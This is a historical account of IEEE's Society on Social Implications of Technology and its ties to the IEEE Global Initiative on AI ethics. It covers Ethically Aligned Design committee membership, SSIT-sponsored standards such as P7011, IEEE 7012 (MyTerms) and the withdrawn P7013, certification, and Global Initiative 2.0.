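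IEEE credits Arkin as the committee's "Founding Co-Chair" and gives his post at Georgia Tech, but does not mention SSIT. The chapter's reading lists include nine works that he wrote alone or with others. All four works on deception are his, and they cover search and rescue, one of the committee's examples of when deception might be necessary. The question about charitable acts comes from an article he wrote with Jason Borenstein, a Georgia Tech colleague who also sat on the committee. The cited research closely matches the committee's questions, although a reading list does not identify who drafted a passage. None of this research is SSIT's work as a society, and none of the nine works is an article from its magazine.

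### Hall's committee and the policy chapter

Hall was a founding co-chair of the policy committee with Kay Firth-Butterfield. In 2016 the committee was mainly interested in faster adoption of AI. By 2019, under Peter Brooks and Mina Hanna, it had moved somewhat towards public oversight. In Version 2, the summary of the committee's aims included developing "workforce expertise" and attaining leadership in research. In the First Edition, IEEE replaced these with developing government expertise and making governance and ethics core parts of research, development, purchasing and use.

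The committee recommended that countries coordinate their rules, base them on human rights, and prepare for cases in which new uses of A/IS do not fit existing law. It also proposed an international forum of companies, governments and civil society groups to agree on good practice, and technical help for journalists covering the subject. Its suggested reading included Arkin's 2016 article on the ethics of autonomous systems. The contributor list does not separate Hall's ideas from those of the other 27 people on it, so his part in the change of emphasis is unknown.

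Hall's entry lists SSIT last among his affiliations and identifies him as a member, with no office given. His is the only entry that mentions SSIT among the 71 in the contributor lists for the chapters on general principles, affective computing and policy.

### SSIT on the Executive Committee in 2019

By March 2019 the Executive Committee had three officers and fourteen other members. Adamson was still on it, but Arkin and Hall were not, and IEEE does not say when or why they left. Stephen Diamond of the Computer Society and Yu Yuan of the Consumer Electronics Society had also left, so the departures were not limited to SSIT. None of the four people with SSIT posts in the 2016 lists chaired a committee in 2019, and the ecosystem mapping committee, where Jim Isaak had served, is not among the committees that IEEE thanked.

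Paul Cunningham succeeded Adamson as SSIT's president in 2017, but the 2019 list includes Adamson and not Cunningham. This suggests that Adamson held his seat as an individual, since a seat belonging to the society would probably have passed to the new president.

The 2019 acknowledgements also omit IEEE's thanks to SSIT as a body, but this means little because they name people and committees and have no equivalent of the 2016 list of twelve organisations. SSIT appears elsewhere in the volume in a new role, as the society supporting three of the standards projects.

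The clearest joint work between a leader of SSIT and the leaders of the Initiative appeared outside EAD. In 2019 Adamson, a past president of SSIT, published "Designing a value-driven future for ethical autonomous and intelligent systems" in the *Proceedings of the IEEE* with Chatila and Havens, the Initiative's chair and executive director. This was a closer collaboration than any recorded in the committee lists. The title's idea that values should drive design is also the premise of the First Edition's chapter on methods, which came from the committee that Chatila co-chaired. According to IEEE's summary of that chapter, developers should start from human well-being and freedom, because machines should serve people "and not the other way around", and then judge a system by its wider social costs and benefits as well as by the money it makes for its owner. The paper was the work of three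 individuals and did not commit SSIT to the First Edition's recommendations.

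## Standards and the renewed Initiative, 2019 to 2026

The First Edition of EAD ends with a list of fourteen standards projects, three of them sponsored by SSIT. Sponsorship gave SSIT formal oversight of the text of a standard, which it never had over EAD through the committees that wrote it. By late 2026, one of the three projects was a published standard, one was unfinished after almost nine years, and one no longer existed.

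### From an idea to a standard

An idea from the Initiative has to go through a process outside it to become a standard. The idea's supporters fill in a project authorization request, a form that sets out what the standard will cover, why it is needed and who has a stake in it. The standards committee of a sponsoring society reviews the form and, if satisfied, sends it to NesCom, the IEEE SA committee that screens new projects. Once IEEE SA's Standards Board authorizes the project, a working group writes the draft. The sponsor decides when the draft is ready for a ballot, the working group deals with the voters' comments, and the Standards Board approves the final text.

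SSIT's standards committee held its first meeting on 22 February 2018 and reviewed a request for a standard on facial analysis. Members approved the request with two corrections, a note that facial recognition did not include iris scanning and a better list of stakeholders, according to the committee's *Meeting Minutes February 22, 2018* (2018).

A sponsor also hears progress reports, helps working groups find members and can close a failing group, but it does not write the standard. Members of a sponsor's committee do not have to belong to the society. Hailey and Bennett, for example, encouraged applicants to SSIT's committee to join an IEEE society but did not require it.

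### The fourteen projects

Of the fourteen projects in the First Edition, IEEE lists the Computer Society as the supporter of six, SSIT of three, the Robotics and Automation Society of two, and three other societies of one each. IEEE names an EAD committee as the inspiration for eight of the projects. The other six are SSIT's three and three that other societies support, on algorithmic bias, robot ontologies and fail-safe design.

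At least two of SSIT's projects were connected to the Initiative, despite the missing credit. When IEEE announced P7011, on news sources, and P7012, on privacy terms, in May 2018, it described both as "inspired by work being done by" the Initiative. It also said that Doc Searls, a writer on the relationship between customers and companies, had initiated P7012. The idea for P7012 therefore probably came from Searls, and the Initiative provided a venue for it. The Initiative's First Edition also says that people need ways to "create and curate the terms and conditions" for access to their data, which is close to what P7012 set out to provide.

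### The SSIT Standards Committee

IEEE approved SSIT as a standards sponsor on 28 September 2017. Hailey and Bennett wrote that the growth of the P7000 series had made the society look like "the natural home" for standards on ethics, sustainability and social issues. Adamson and Cunningham recruited the first officers with the help of IEEE staff and the "enthusiastic support" of Havens. Victoria Hailey, a consultant with almost 20 years' experience of international standards, became chair, and Sara Jordan, then known as Mattingly-Jordan, became vice-chair. Beth-Anne Schuelke-Leech of the University of Windsor soon joined as secretary and had succeeded Hailey as chair by May 2019.

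That July, in *Why is SSIT involved in Standards Making?*, Schuelke-Leech and Jordan (2019) explained the committee's purpose to SSIT's members. They argued that engineers need practical advice on measuring the social effects of what they build, and that standards are a tool engineers already use. The committee would take on ethically contentious technologies such as facial recognition and help engineers notice social effects at every stage, from design to decommissioning. Schuelke-Leech and Jordan called the P7000 series "closely associated" with the Initiative.

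They also dated SSIT's collaboration with IEEE SA on standards to 2016, but SSIT became a sponsor only in September 2017, and IEEE SA approved the society's first two projects that December. They may have been counting informal contacts or using the year the Initiative began.

Jordan held positions in both bodies. She had served on Initiative committees since 2016, and the First Edition lists her as chair of its glossary project. At SSIT she was vice-chair of the Standards Committee and then its chair until early 2021. In December 2020, after talks with Havens and Karen McCabe, the committee agreed to start a paper on ethically aligned design for standards, according to the IEEE SSIT Standards Committee's *Meeting #25 Minutes* (2020). Jordan and Havens were still working on it a month later, shortly before she stepped down.

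Havens, the Initiative's executive director, attended the SSIT Standards Committee's second meeting, in April 2018, and was a voting member by December 2019. This gave him a vote on SSIT's standards projects, including on the decision to end one of them. Neither he nor Jordan was on the committee in August 2026, according to its membership page, *IEEE Society on Social Implications of Technology Standards Committee*. Adamson was one of its 22 voting members, and the only one to give SSIT as an affiliation.

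### What became of the three projects

| Project | Subject | Project approved | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P7011 | Rating the trustworthiness of news sources | December 2017 | In development |
| P7012 | Machine-readable privacy terms | December 2017 | Published in January 2026 as IEEE 7012-2025 |
| P7013 | Automated facial analysis | After April 2018 | Withdrawn by January 2020 |

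P7013 had a promising start. Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab reported on its progress to the committee in 2018. By September 2019 the working group had a new chair, Marie-Jose Montpetit, and demand for a standard was clear. Biometric Update's *IEEE takes on biometric standards for facial recognition to avoid social harms* reported that officials in Somerville and Oakland had cited the lack of technical standards as a reason for banning facial recognition.

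Three months later the committee dissolved the group on a motion from Havens, and nobody objected. The IEEE SSIT Standards Committee's *Meeting #13 Minutes* (2019) list only the topics discussed, which were the project's terms, the group's leadership and its prospects of making progress soon. Members still wanted work on facial analysis to continue. By January they had formally withdrawn the project and begun to gather people for a new one, according to the IEEE SSIT Standards Committee's *Meeting #14 Notes* (2020). In February they widened the subject to the use of biometric data for identification and planned a meeting for the spring. The IEEE SSIT Standards Committee's *PARs Under Development*, a list of SSIT's standards work from July 2026, includes no such project.

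P7011 remains active but unfinished. It is meant to standardize a partly automated process for rating the factual accuracy of news stories and using those ratings to produce a scorecard for each online publisher. IEEE SA says the standard will define an algorithm for this, using open-source software. In January 2021 the working group's vice-chair blamed slow progress on the "complex nature of the scope", according to the IEEE SSIT Standards Committee's *Meeting #26 Minutes* (2021). The committee discussed an extension in May 2023. By December 2024 the group had an acting chair, Karen Bennet, who had trained a language model on the draft so that she could catch up by asking it questions, according to the committee's *Meeting 73 Minutes* (2024).

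The difficulty probably lies in the task as much as in the management. A working group must agree on who decides what is accurate before it can agree on how to score a story's accuracy. In November 2025 IEEE SA approved another SSIT project in the same field, P7020, on transparency and source integrity in the media, while P7011 remained on the list.

### How the privacy standard works

Websites normally write the terms on which they collect personal data, and a visitor can only accept them or leave. IEEE 7012-2025 reverses the roles. The individual offers the terms, and the company decides whether to accept. The procedure in IEEE SA's *IEEE Standard for Machine Readable Privacy Terms* (2026) has five steps:

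1. An independent, neutral, non-business organisation keeps a roster of standard agreements.
2. The individual chooses one agreement, or a set of acceptable ones, from the roster.
3. The individual's software points the company's software to that choice. It can use any suitable protocol.
4. The company accepts one of the agreements or declines. The standard does not cover negotiation over the wording.
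5. If the company accepts, both sides sign electronically and keep matching records, which either can retrieve later for an audit or a dispute.

For example, a browser might offer an online shop an agreement that allows the shop to use an address for delivery but not to pass it on. IEEE SA compares the roster to Creative Commons licences, which let artists choose from a few ready-made sets of permissions. The standard applies to websites, apps and AI agents, and anyone can download it for free.

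The project took eight years. In June 2024, SSIT's committee considered releasing the draft for ballot, and by April 2025 the draft had passed its first ballot. The Standards Board approved it in November 2025. Searls, who by then chaired the working group, helped launch the standard in London early in 2026 under the nickname MyTerms, as InfoQ's *MyTerms* (2026) reported. Customer Commons, a non-profit with which Searls is affiliated, worked for the standard's creation and owns the MyTerms trademark.

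The fourth step is the weak point, because the standard lets companies accept a customer's terms but doesn't give them a reason to. A business that earns money from tracking has a good reason to refuse, and the visitor is then presumably left with the company's own terms again. MyTerms therefore depends on enough companies wanting customers who insist on privacy, or on lawmakers giving the offered terms some legal force.

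### SSIT's later projects

SSIT has sponsored far more than the three projects in the First Edition. By July 2026 its committee listed five published standards and recommended practices, 26 projects of its own in development and seven more that it shared with other societies. Three of the five published documents, including IEEE 7012, belong to the 7000 series. IEEE 7014-2024 covers "emulated empathy", in which systems detect or imitate emotion, and IEEE 7014.1-2026 applies the subject to general-purpose AI that acts as a partner. The other two documents cover the purchase of AI systems and the provenance of Indigenous peoples' data.

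Some of these projects continue work from the Initiative. IEEE 7014 deals with much the same problems as EAD's affective computing chapter. Extended reality was the subject of one of the chapters that IEEE left out of the First Edition, but work on it continues in SSIT. Monique Morrow, who co-chaired the committee responsible for that chapter and sat on the Initiative's Executive Committee, now chairs two SSIT projects in the field: P7030, on the ethics of extended reality, and P7016, on the "ethically aligned design" of metaverse systems.

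Other projects respond to newer technology. P7022, for example, will set requirements for trustworthy generative and agentic AI in businesses. IEEE SA approved it in March 2026 as a joint project of SSIT and the Computer Society's AI committee. It will require continuous monitoring and a way to escalate problems, but its scope excludes controls on multi-step autonomous planning. This is a large exclusion for a standard that covers agents, because agents work mostly by planning and carrying out a series of steps.

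### Whether the principles reach practice

In an article for the committee's website in April 2019, a few weeks after the First Edition came out, Schuelke-Leech gave reasons why widely praised principles might still change little in how engineers work. She called EAD an "excellent overview" of the challenges, but wrote that, with a few exceptions, ethical and societal impacts "have never been the focus of engineering work". Engineers study ethics in a compulsory university course and agree to codes of conduct, which then seem remote from their daily tasks.

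Her examples included Volkswagen's software for detecting emissions tests. She thought the engineers clearly knew it was illegal but may not have seen the resulting damage to health as their responsibility. If she was right, better principles would not have helped much, because nothing in the engineers' work obliged them to apply any. She relied on a few famous scandals rather than a survey of practice, but she identified a real weakness in voluntary guidance.

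IEEE answered that EAD was only the first stage. Standards would turn the principles into procedures, and certification would let outsiders check the results. The First Edition announced a program to create marks for transparency, accountability and the reduction of algorithmic bias. IEEE SA now offers certification under the name CertifAIEd and trains assessors to judge systems against its ethics criteria. It also sells a course for designers that "helps bridge the gap between principles and practice", according to IEEE SA's *Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (AIS)*.

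Turning principles into procedures was slow. Ben Bland, who chaired the group writing IEEE 7014, hoped to send a draft to ballot in March 2021, but the standard is dated 2024. In January 2021 he reported that the group had plenty of good discussion but great difficulty turning it into concise text. Members struggled to decide how much behaviour to dictate and how much to leave to the standard's users. The group also had no voting members from East Asia, a familiar problem for the Initiative.

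Even so, at least five of the eleven projects that other societies supported in 2019 have become standards, including those on ethical design processes, transparency and algorithmic bias. IEEE 7012 brings the total to at least six of the original fourteen projects.

It is much harder to tell how many organisations use the standards. In April 2025 SSIT's committee was still looking for "quantitative measures on how standards are being used" and planned to ask its working groups for help, according to the IEEE SSIT Standards Committee's *Meeting #77 Minutes* (2025), which implies that it had no good figures on adoption. IEEE's reply to the objection is sensible as a plan, but publishing a voluntary standard does not show that anyone has changed a product because of it.

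### Global Initiative 2.0

The Initiative's Executive Committee agreed in 2023 to relaunch the program, partly in response to large language models and other generative AI. IEEE SA's *The IEEE Global Initiative 2.0 on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* sets out four areas of work:

- a subgroup to explore a new family of standards for generative AI and large language models;
- toolkits for particular industries and parts of government;
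- a community of "AI Safety Champions" to share expertise and good practice;
- a campaign to make the IEEE 7000 series better known.

The last item is further evidence that the existing standards had not reached everyone IEEE SA had in mind.

The central idea is "safety by design". IEEE SA contrasts it with AI governance that concentrates on reducing risks, and wants developers to build safety into a system from the start and assess it throughout the system's life. In a May 2024 interview, the Carnegie Council's *Beneficial AI*, Chatila similarly favoured putting safety first over focusing on risk, and drew a parallel with aviation.

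The idea takes the Initiative back towards its 2016 demand for "verifiably safe and secure" systems, which the First Edition had softened. It also brings back the old difficulty, because a general-purpose language model, unlike an aircraft, has neither a limited set of functions nor broad agreement among engineers on what counts as a failure. IEEE concedes that people often misunderstand "safety" when they apply the term to systems that combine technology and society, but its outline of the program does not define it.

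IEEE SA planned a report called "Beyond Risk Framing in AI Governance" as the main output. IEEE SA's description of the plan dates from 2024 or later, since it gives the Initiative's age as over eight years. In 2026 IEEE SA celebrated the program's tenth anniversary and credited it with bringing together over 700 experts, fewer than in the broad count its Board of Governors gave in 2019.

In its description of Global Initiative 2.0, IEEE SA does not name any officers or mention SSIT. Adamson was on the Executive Committee in 2019 and may have taken part in the 2023 decision, but IEEE SA does not list the members who made it. Chatila's interview shows that he shared the new program's outlook but does not show that he led it.

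SSIT's documented ties in these years are with IEEE SA's standards work. SSIT announced that Ruth Lewis, its vice president for standards, was elected a member-at-large of IEEE SA for 2027–2028. This probably means a seat on IEEE SA's Board of Governors, where an SSIT officer would have a say, as an individual, in overseeing both the standards and the Initiative.
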